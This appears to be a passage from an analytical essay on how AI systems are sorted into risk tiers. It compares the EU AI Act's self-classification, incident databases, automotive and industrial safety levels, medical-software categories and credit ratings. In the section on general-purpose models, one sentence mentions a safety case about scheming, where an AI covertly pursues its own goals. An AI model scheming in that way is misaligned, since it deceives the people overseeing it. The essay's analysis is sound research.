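In practice, under most schemes, the organisation that must carry out the duties assigns the tier, rather than online workers or researchers. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, studied how this works inside a company with more than 100,000 staff. They built an online questionnaire that leads users to a tier and tested it with 78 employees. Eleven used it on real projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone.

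The researchers saw several employees misread a term and put their system in the wrong tier. When asked about banned practices, some considered how somebody might abuse their system instead of what it was for. Others struggled to say whether their system was a "safety component", a term that EU laws define in different ways. Systems with many functions, or with features still undecided, were particularly hard to classify.

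Schnitzer and colleagues show how mistakes happen but do not report an error rate. Half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, nine of whom named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. Access to an expert got the highest rating of any kind of support, but only six people clicked the button for an expert's contact details.

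These employees had little to gain from a wrong answer, but a company often has more at stake. According to a study for the Commission's impact assessment, quoted by the institute, a company with 50 employees would spend an estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one product into compliance. This expense is a strong reason to read a vague definition narrowly. A company that fears fines may instead read it broadly, and appliedAI expected firms to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt. Incentives can therefore cause errors in either direction, apart from the deliberate "risk hacking" that critics warn about.

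Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers classify their own hiring tools and have money at stake in the result. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify the candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which under the city's rules includes giving the tool's output more weight than any other criterion. The employer decides whether its tool meets this test, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes that the law doesn't apply.

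Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily misclassify their tools. Some may not use any, some may use them in a way the law exempts, and some may be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because the documents are missing from the website in all three cases.

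A later audit suggests that some of the silence hid violations. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported on the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The 17 cases were unproven and the sample was small, but the gap shows that a low number of recorded errors can result from limited checking.

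US federal agencies also classify their own uses of AI. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office told them to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memo lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency may decide that a particular use does not meet the definition. The agency classifies a use it knows about, which is an advantage over labeling a product. But officials can also avoid the safeguards by arguing that a person, not the AI, makes the decision.

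The number of high-impact uses in an agency's AI inventory doesn't show whether the agency classified its uses correctly. In December 2023, before the "high-impact" category existed, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate information in their inventories. To estimate the misclassification rate, auditors would need to reclassify a sample of uses, including some rated low-impact, without seeing the agencies' ratings.

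### Recorded incidents by tier

Incident records come closer to measuring harm. If tiers follow risk, systems in higher tiers should cause more harm, or worse harm, per system than those in lower tiers. Incident counts alone can't test this, because tiers may differ in size. If 90% of systems were low-risk and 10% were high-risk, and each tier accounted for half of all incidents, the tiers would look equally dangerous, but a high-risk system would be nine times as likely to be involved in an incident. The duties placed on high-risk systems complicate the comparison further, because they should reduce incidents in that tier if they work.

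Zhang and colleagues grouped 264,776 news reports in several languages into 54,386 incidents and gave each incident one of the EU's four risk levels. For a sample of 2,285 incidents, a language model proposed the labels and experts corrected them. The experts agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this figure covers all the labels together, not just the risk level.

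Language models matched the experts' risk level only about half the time, though they correctly identified whether an incident occurred before or after deployment in more than 90% of cases. Extra training on the experts' labels raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 80% at identifying whether a human or an AI system caused the incident, but only from 51% to 54% on risk level. That model then labelled all 54,386 incidents, so any comparison of tiers across them depends on a classifier whose risk levels differ from the experts' in almost half of cases.

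One likely reason is that news stories leave out the system's intended purpose, which the law uses to set the tier. Reporters describe who was hurt and what went wrong, and have little reason to quote the provider's instructions, where that purpose is stated. A labeller may then infer the tier from the damage. This would make the data circular, because systems labelled high-risk for causing serious accidents would count as evidence that high-risk systems cause serious accidents. Zhang and colleagues warn that the labels are not legal judgements and that press coverage misses many harms.

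Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18% of the incident labels, fraud and targeted manipulation 12%, and false or misleading information 11%. Many of these harms come from people who use an ordinary tool for a purpose its provider never intended. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to deceive someone may be using a product made for dubbing films. The law correctly puts that product in a light tier based on its stated purpose, but the tier wasn't designed to capture this kind of harm.

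Several lawsuits allege severe harm from chatbots that were never sold for a sensitive purpose. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, alleging that its chatbot contributed to his suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old made similar allegations against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Both cases arose in the United States, where the AI Act does not apply. Under the Act, a companion chatbot with no use listed as high-risk would normally have only transparency duties. A notice that the character is not a real person is unlikely to protect a teenager who already knows that. The Act also bans exploiting children's vulnerabilities, which could apply to some designs.

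The allegations are grave, but they don't show how often chatbots cause such harm, and a low tier may be right on average despite a few terrible outcomes. They do weaken the idea that systems in a low tier pose only trivial risks. They also show why context matters, since a chatbot that is harmless entertainment for most adults may be dangerous for a child in crisis who talks to it for hours every night.

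### Four causes of error

A system can be put in the wrong tier, or in none, because the law is vague, information is missing, incentives are bad, or the system's risk really depends on context. The first three would cause trouble for any scheme, even one that assessed every use separately. One way to identify the fourth is to imagine a clear law and an honest assessor who knows everything about the system and its uses. If one label still can't fit, the problem is the use of a single label.

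Most of the doubt in the 2023 count comes from vague law. For instance, appliedAI could not tell whether the European or the national definition of critical infrastructure applied, or whether a bank that searches for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police. Lawmakers or courts can answer such questions without changing the number of tiers. The 40% share of unclear cases is therefore not evidence that 40% of AI systems are too varied for a single tier.

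The institute could not classify 69 startups, in some cases because information was missing. One startup offered an agent that monitors the news, but the reviewers could not tell from its website whether the agent writes new text or only finds articles, and the transparency duties depend on which it does. Another sold software that tracks people's movements in videos for sports clubs and medical clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify those people. The companies presumably know these details, but an outside researcher often can't find them out, so the share of unclassifiable startups exaggerates the difficulty a provider would face.

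Incentives can affect a rating when the assessor benefits from the result. New York's employers had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover their tools, and the city found few of the potential violations that a second set of auditors found. The remedy is independent checking with access to records. Other kinds of rating have the same problem, and rating each use separately would give companies more ratings to influence.

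**Dependence on context** would remain even without the other three causes, because an honest, fully informed assessor applying a clear law would still have to ask where the customer plans to use the product. The institute gives the example of predictive maintenance, software that estimates when a machine will fail. It may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk for wind turbines, which are critical infrastructure. Document analysis can be high-risk in human resources and low-risk in marketing.

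Shift planning is a less clear example. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a tool that plans shifts from the expected number of customers might be low-risk, but one that uses the characteristics of individual employees might easily be high-risk. If these are two products, they differ in design, and each can have its own accurate label. But if a single product lets the manager turn on the use of employee data, its tier depends on a setting the provider may never see.

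A system can also be hard to classify for more than one reason. The institute could not classify a battery analysis platform because its tier depends on whether it performs a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product. The problem is missing information if the company sells the platform for only one of these purposes but does not say so on its website. But if the company sells it for both, and for electric scooter fleets as well, the platform has no single correct tier, even when all its uses are known.

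None of these studies reports what share of errors comes from context. The 69 unclassified startups, 11% of the sample, don't set an upper limit, because the institute gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. A company with a low-risk document summariser and a high-risk health tool therefore counts as high-risk, and the difference between its uses does not show in the results. The institute's reviewers classified each use before combining them, so a table showing how many startups have uses in more than one tier would be a good first estimate. It would still miss products whose risk varies within a single described use.

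## How safety engineering ties a risk class to the situation of use

For decades, safety engineers have sorted risks into a few classes in fields where risk also depends on context. Their standards for cars, industrial plants and medical software all use ordered classes, each with its own requirements, much like AI tiers. But a class usually applies to something narrower than a product, such as one fault in one driving situation.

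### One fault in two places

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers first list the ways a system could malfunction, then consider each malfunction in different driving situations. If the combination could hurt someone, it is a "hazardous event" and gets three scores. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, give the definitions from the standard's 2011 edition:

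- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure measures how often drivers are in the situation, from E0 (incredible) through E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (almost every drive).
- Controllability measures whether the driver or others at risk could avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3. At C1 at least 99% of people usually could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

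The scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. The standard uses a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three scores. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower sum, or with a zero for any score, get no ASIL. Engineers label them QM, for "quality management", because ordinary quality control is enough.

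Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard for no reason.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway in normal traffic | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Motorway in a rare ice storm | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | B |
| Car park at walking pace | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | QM |

The same fault in the same car gets the highest risk level on the motorway but no level in the car park. On the motorway, a lorry may hit the car from behind at full speed, and its driver has almost no time to react. In the car park, the worst likely result is a bruise, and nearly everyone nearby can stop in time.

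Adding ordinal scores is questionable in a typical risk matrix, but it is easier to defend here because some steps between scores represent a roughly tenfold change. Moving from C1 to C2, for example, raises the share of people who may fail to avoid the harm from 1% to 10%. If every step were tenfold, adding the scores would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car-industry projects, all involving the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. Only the circumstances varied, including the road layout, weather, speeds and nearby traffic. The risk levels ranged from QM to C, so a single level for the malfunction would have been wrong for many of the cases.

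### The strictest situation sets the requirement

A car can't have one braking system for motorways and another for car parks, so engineers still have to combine the levels. The standard requires a safety goal for each hazardous event with an ASIL. Events can share a goal, which then takes the highest level among them. In the example, the motorway events share the goal that the car must not brake hard without a valid command, so that goal is ASIL D. The requirements derived from it inherit that level, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, and so become stricter. For handling software errors, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at level C, and at level D it also calls for independent parallel redundancy.

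The maximum rule applies here too, but the worst situation sets the level of one safety goal instead of the whole product. For example, a car's radio doesn't have to meet ASIL D just because its brakes do. If the two share a computer, engineers must either show that a fault in the radio software cannot disturb the braking software or develop both to ASIL D.

Controllability is the part of the scheme that AI tiers most obviously lack. By analogy, a fatal overdose caused by the dose adviser would be rated S3, and a tool that nurses use every day would be rated E4. On a ward where the nurse and pharmacist together catch 99% of wrong doses, the event would be rated C1, which gives level B. In a nursing home where a carer works alone at night, it would be rated C3, which gives level D. The human check lowers the level by two steps, but level B still carries duties. This partly answers the worry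 that credit for oversight would let providers escape the rules that keep the oversight in place. However, someone would have to measure how many wrong doses people catch, rather than assume that the pharmacist reads every order.

### Why a rated part does not make a plant safe

IEC 61508 is a more general standard for electronic safety systems, including those that shut down machinery or chemical plants. Its classes are called Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes a SIL as a target for the probability that a defined safety function fails dangerously. The standard has separate targets for functions needed at most once a year and for those needed more often or continuously.

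| Level | Probability of failure when needed (low demand) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (continuous or high demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The target depends on the plant. Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once every ten years, and its owner will accept a rupture once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown can fail at most once in 500 emergencies, a probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. If the pressure becomes dangerous once a year instead, the same equipment can fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies for the same accepted rupture rate, which is SIL 3. Both calculations assume that whatever raises the pressure doesn't also disable the shutdown.

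Suppliers nevertheless advertise "SIL 3" pumps and sensors. Redmill calls it incorrect to speak of a component as having a SIL, and the standard's publisher agrees. According to the publisher's guidance, reproduced in Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508*, a level applies to a safety function, and a design may fail to comply even if every part is suitable for the required level, for instance because someone installed a part incorrectly. A component can have a SIL "capability", but according to Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, this only limits the highest level that can be claimed for a function using the component.

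A safety function can have a lower SIL than any of its parts simply because their chances of failure add up. Suppose a shutdown needs a sensor, a controller and a valve, and each fails in 0.4% of emergencies, which is within the SIL 2 band. The shutdown fails if any of them does, which happens in about 1.2% of emergencies, so it only reaches SIL 1.

A safety integrity level (SIL) also leaves out which quality of the system matters. Redmill gives the example of an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart. Controllers needed the system to recover quickly, which a SIL doesn't measure because it is about reliability.

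Engineers can rarely prove that software meets the target. One failure in 10⁸ hours is one in more than 11,000 years, far longer than anyone can test. The level therefore mainly sets how carefully engineers must develop the system. Redmill warns against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. The same caution applies to the AI Act. A provider that meets every high-risk requirement has followed a demanding process but has not shown how often its product will harm someone.

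### Parts built before anyone knows the car

Many suppliers make parts for cars that don't exist yet. ISO 26262 allows this through the "safety element out of context", a part developed on the basis of stated assumptions about where and how others will use it. A chip maker might assume that the chip will stay below 125°C, that another device will monitor its power supply, and that the brake computer will check its signal every ten milliseconds. It might then develop the chip to level D under those assumptions and give its customers the list of assumptions.

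The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, must check every assumption against the real design. If the brake computer checks the signal only every fifty milliseconds, the supplier's safety analysis doesn't hold for that car. The integrator has to change the car, or have the part modified and analysed again. The level D on the chip's data sheet therefore applies only in a car that meets the supplier's assumptions.

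### Ariane 5

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when nobody checks such assumptions. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's design, including its software, was almost identical to one that had worked well on Ariane 4.

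One software function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the function after lift-off, but the engineers left it running. It calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767.

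The number had always fit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they thought it could not get too large and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%.

The error shut down the backup unit and, within a fraction of a second, the active unit. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket began to break apart and triggered its own self-destruct system. Both units failed because they ran the same software and met the same conditions. Duplicate units protect against a random hardware fault, but not against a mistaken assumption built into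 both.

The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In the full-flight simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the technical reasons for this valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket. The board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, which is close to what a safety element out of context requires. If such a declaration had stated the largest horizontal speed the software could handle, someone could have compared it with the planned flight path.

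Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputes the Board's emphasis on software and attributes the accident to a failure of system engineering, which calls for a different remedy. Better programming might have caught the unprotected conversion, but the software was adequate for Ariane 4, the rocket it was written for. A safety label that was accurate for Ariane 4 would therefore have been no guide to the software's safety on Ariane 5.

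### What carries over to general-purpose models

A general-purpose model resembles a safety element out of context, because its developer sells it to companies whose products the developer hasn't seen. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They conclude that such a customer would benefit from a component safety case, a structured argument for the model's safety that the customer could use in arguing for the safety of its own robots. Developers don't currently supply component safety cases. The closest example the researchers found was a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals.

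A list of assumptions like the chip maker's works best for narrow products. A model developer could state that it has not tested the model on doses for children, and that its results assume a qualified person reviews each answer. The company building the hospital's dose adviser can check both points, block questions about children, and require a nurse to confirm each dose. This would shift attention towards the finished product, which now gets little. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) cites a finding that more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% the full system.

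Tying a risk class to the situation of use works much less well for an assistant that people can use for anything. A chip receives voltages within a known range, but people can type anything into a chatbot, so its developer cannot list every assumption on which safe use depends. Engineers who rate driving situations can also look up typical exposure values in catalogues from the German car industry, but no such catalogue exists for how often carers ask chatbots about morphine.

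*CUBICS* (2026) offers a partial solution for machine-learning components in vehicles. Each component has a contract whose safety guarantees depend on the current situation, so a camera system could have a strong guarantee in daylight and a weak one in fog. A car can detect fog, but a chatbot asked about paracetamol may be unable to tell whether the user is a pharmacist, a worried parent or someone planning to take an overdose.

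A public chatbot often has no integrator either. When a shop manager pastes CVs into a chat window, nobody with engineering knowledge stands between the developer and the use. The component may also change without notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes and capabilities, so a customer who checked the assumptions for one model may get answers from another.

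It is also harder to separate the uses of an AI model than the systems in a car. Engineers can isolate the braking software from the radio, but the same model weights draft the slogans and recommend the doses. A company can still separate the products built around the model by giving each its own permissions, filters and human checks. It could then apply strict duties to dose advice without imposing all of them on the advertising agency, but it couldn't rule out that an update meant to improve the slogans would make the dose advice worse.

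ISO 26262 covers only harm from malfunctions. The car industry needed a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Similarly, a tool that ranks job applicants can treat some of them unfairly while working as its designers intended. Most harm from language models is probably closer to this kind than to harm from malfunctions.

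### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has a simpler way to include context. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* explains that the forum's 2014 framework sorts software that is itself a medical device into four categories by its impact on patients or public health, with Category IV having the highest impact. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's information plays in their care.

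| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The same calculation can therefore fall into different categories. Software that sets the dose for a patient in intensive care and controls the pump would be category IV. If it recommends the dose and a doctor decides, it would probably be category III. A tool that gives general information about medicines for a mild rash would be category I. If the manufacturer intends the software for several conditions, the maximum rule still applies, but the software takes the highest category only among the medical uses the manufacturer has stated.

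The table looks like a risk matrix, but it has no axis for probability. This is partly deliberate, because there is no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests that assessors can set the probability of a software failure to 1 and estimate the likelihood of harm from other factors where possible. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't lower the estimated risk for software that makes fewer mistakes.

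The 2025 document, which supplements the four categories, goes further on context by treating two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. The features it lists as relevant include whether the user is a specialist or a layperson, whether the software acts by itself, and whether its output comes early or late in a patient's care. It also says completely rigid categories may not always be possible or beneficial. All of this still depends on how the manufacturer describes the product, and the IMDRF advises against very general or open-ended statements of purpose. A chatbot whose developer states no medical purpose gets no category, even if nurses use it every day.

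### How consistently engineers assign the classes

Rating each situation separately requires many more judgements than rating a product once, and experts often disagree about them. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with 12 engineers with experience of car safety assessments. The engineers, in three groups, rated the hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and of the pod braking unintentionally.

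In the first round, the three groups gave three different levels to each event. After some members changed groups, two groups rated the collision ASIL C and the third rated it QM, a difference of three levels. The third group would have applied none of the standard's safety requirements to a collision for which the other two would have applied demanding ones.

Small disagreements can produce differences this large. One group might rate an event S3, E4 and C3, and another might rate it S2, E3 and C2. The ratings differ by only one step on each scale, but the first set adds up to 10, which gives level D, and the second to 7, which gives level A.

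The researchers then gave the groups rules for severity and controllability, based on things like speed and distance. Agreement did not improve at first. By the last round, all three groups rated the unintended braking ASIL A, although one still rated its severity higher than the others did. Ratings of the collision continued to differ by up to two levels. Exposure ratings also varied. The researchers had provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4.

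This test was small, and the case was awkward because the standard's definition of controllability assumes a driver and the pod had none. Rules can also lead people to agree on a doubtful answer. In several conditions, the rules rated a pod travelling at 11–16 km/h as easier to control than a slower one, and the researchers had told participants not to question the rules.

Training and a narrower task seem to help engineers agree. In the SAFARI project, two engineers independently reviewed each case after a training phase and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. They were reviewing completed analyses of a single malfunction, which is easier than writing new ones, and the 90% covers written descriptions as well as scores.

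Automation doesn't yet solve the problem. Wu and colleagues had nine language models, including GPT-5.5, rate cases from the same collection. The models described the hazards plausibly but assigned levels poorly. The best F1 score, averaged over the levels with rare ones counting equally, was 0.261 out of 1. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models gave no ASIL to 41% of the events that experts had rated A to C, up from 15%. These errors are dangerous because they understate the risk, though newer models may do better.

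Khastgir and colleagues note that higher levels cost more to develop, which also gives companies a reason to prefer low ratings. Uncertainty can lead to higher ratings instead. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) argues that variation between raters justifies pessimistic ratings, and *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) warns that the standard's tables may set exposure too high. *From risks to requirements*, a study of machinery makers by Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, says that too high a level means paying for unnecessary components and testing, while too low a level increases the risk of accidents.

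Classes tied to situations are more relevant than product labels, but not necessarily more reliable. Their advantage is that they let people see what they disagree about. If two groups give a car different levels, they can check whether they differ over how often drivers use motorways or over how quickly the driver behind can react. But two people who give a chatbot different tiers may have imagined different users without knowing it.

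### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more fundamental argument against labelling components. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and no part has it alone. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what flows through it, when it opens and what the plant's operators believe it is doing.

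Reliability and safety are therefore different properties. A system can cause an accident even if every part meets its specification, and a part can fail without endangering anyone. Ariane 5 is an example of the first case. The Board noted that the supplier of the inertial reference system was only following its specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error. Even a safety device can be a hazard. Redmill points out that a fire control system could release its smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire.

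Leveson instead analyses control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the accidents they want to prevent and work out how each command in the system could contribute to them. A command can be dangerous if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. For the dose adviser, this would reveal problems that testing the model's answers would miss. The model may recommend the correct dose after the nurse has already given one, or the hospital's software may show the recommendation beside the wrong patient's name.

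This argument is stronger against labels on models than against classes in general. It applies only weakly to an ASIL, because a hazard such as "unintended braking on a motorway" already includes the road, the traffic and the driver behind. It applies partly to the weapon thresholds in AI companies' policies, because the model has the dangerous ability wherever someone uses it, but building a weapon also takes materials and a laboratory. It applies much more strongly to a single rating for a model's overall safety, because a model's safety, like the valve's, depends on the situation in which it is used.

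The kind of analysis Leveson wants is difficult because somebody has to know the whole system. A carmaker decides what goes into its car, employs the engineers who analyse it and can test it on a track. The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, each with its own software, staff and procedures. A hospital using the model knows its wards but can't inspect the model, so the analysis would need information from both the hospital and the developer.

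## What one letter hides in credit ratings

Safety engineers rate one fault in one situation, but credit rating agencies try to put almost every kind of debt on one scale. Their letters run from AAA down to C or D, and regulators have long attached duties to them, much as the AI Act attaches duties to tiers. Credit provides better evidence than most fields of how well such labels work, because a borrower either pays on time or defaults, and the agencies have decades of records.

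### What a rating claims

S&P Global Ratings (2009) describes its ratings as a relative ranking of how likely borrowers are to pay what they owe. Higher-rated debt should default less often than lower-rated debt, but the agency attaches no percentage to any letter. It also considers who gets paid first in a bankruptcy, how much investors would recover and how suddenly the borrower could deteriorate. S&P expresses all these factors on "a simple, one-dimensional scale" but has no formula for combining them.

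*Rating Symbols and Definitions* (Moody's, 2023) gives more weight to the size of the loss. Suppose one bond has a 2% chance of default and its investors would recover 90% of their money, so its expected loss is 0.2%. Another has a 1% chance of default, but its investors would recover only 40%, so its expected loss is 0.6%. One honest agency could rank the second bond safer because it is less likely to default, while another could rank the first safer because its expected loss is lower.

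A credit rating agency can rate a borrower or a specific debt. S&P Global Ratings (2025) typically gives a company's junior debt, which ranks behind other debt in a bankruptcy, a lower letter rating than its senior debt. One company can therefore have several ratings, just as one AI model can be used in tools that write slogans and tools that advise on drug doses, each with a different risk tier.

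### How small errors grow

Structured finance is the clearest example of what a letter rating can leave out. A bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the junior one is worthless, so the senior tranche can get a higher rating than anything in the pool. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites an estimate that about 60% of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

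Their smallest example has two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so two risky bonds have produced one fairly safe security.

The result depends on the assumption of independence. If p is each bond's probability of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the probability that both default is

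p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If p is 10%, the probability that both bonds default is 1% when ρ is 0 and 2.8% when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 1, the bonds always default together, so the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

Banks also pooled tranches and divided them up again. Suppose a bank takes the senior tranches of two pools and creates a new senior tranche that fails only if both fail. If the pools are independent, the new tranche's chance of failing is the product of theirs.

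| Assumption | Each bond | Senior tranche | Second-round senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, ρ = 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| p = 10%, ρ = 0.2 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| p = 20%, ρ = 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
| p = 20%, ρ = 0.2 | 20% | 7.2% | 0.52% |

If the bonds are twice as risky as the bank thought, the first senior tranche is four times as risky and the second is 16 times as risky. If the bank also got the correlation wrong, the second tranche is 52 times as risky. These figures still assume the two pools are independent. If one recession would ruin both, the second round adds no protection.

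Coval and colleagues found similar magnification when they simulated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities of this kind. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default within five years. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, received the lowest investment-grade rating. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches, and the middle tranche of the new pool received AAA.

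Raising the bonds' default probability to 7.5% lowered their own rating only slightly, but the new tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, the new tranche lost half its expected value and dropped off the rating scale. The senior tranches of the original pools, which had also started at AAA, lost only 0.01% of their expected value.

Some of the agencies' assumptions were fragile. Coval and colleagues quote an investor whose firm questioned Fitch about its mortgage model in March 2007. The model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. Fitch's staff said it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. This resembles the unchecked assumption about speed on Ariane 5, although here the investor's firm could expose the problem by asking one question.

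### When the losses come

Two securities can have the same probability of default but fail in very different circumstances. Coval and colleagues compare a catastrophe bond, which fails after a natural disaster such as a hurricane, with a security that fails only if the stock market falls below a certain level. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. An investor with 100 bonds that cover unrelated disasters loses about one a year. An investor with 100 of the market-linked securities usually loses none, but about once a century loses all of them, in the middle of a crash. The average loss is the same, and the two securities may have the same letter rating.

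Senior tranches are backed by a large pool of debts, which evens out the bad luck of individual borrowers. The remaining risk is mostly that many borrowers default together in a recession. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded a much higher return on these tranches than on corporate bonds with the same rating.

Like credit ratings, AI risk tiers leave out whether failures are likely to happen together. If 1,000 hospitals use dose advisers built on different models, the advisers' mistakes will mostly be scattered. If all the hospitals rely on one model, a faulty update could produce the same wrong dose in all of them on the same morning. Each product would have the same tier in both cases, even though simultaneous mistakes could overwhelm the people who are supposed to catch them.

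### What happened after 2007

Between 1978 and 2006, S&P Global Ratings recorded defaults among AAA structured securities in only one year, 2001, when 0.05% defaulted. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the rate was 0.53%, close to the 0.59% for companies rated BBB, while no AAA company defaulted. At BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, 3.45% of structured securities defaulted that year, compared with 0.71% of companies.

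AAA securities should have survived the recession that began in 2007, judging by S&P's own stress scenarios. Under those scenarios, debt rated A should withstand a fall in GDP of up to 6% and unemployment of up to 15%, and AAA debt should withstand another Great Depression. In the recession, US GDP fell by about 4% and unemployment peaked at 10%. But S&P didn't publish the scenarios until 2009, and they don't specify how far house prices might fall.

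CDOs built from other mortgage-linked securities did worst, with estimated write-downs of 65% of the amount issued across all ratings. Of 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 soon fell below investment grade. The FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis, found that the greatest losses fell on firms such as Citigroup and AIG, which had kept exposure to the tranches they considered safest.

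Ordinary mortgage securities did much better. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, and concluded that the agencies had misrated them only modestly. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes average losses of 2.2% for AAA securities backed by prime mortgages and only 0.42% for those backed by subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers. The subprime securities probably did better because they had larger junior tranches to absorb losses first.

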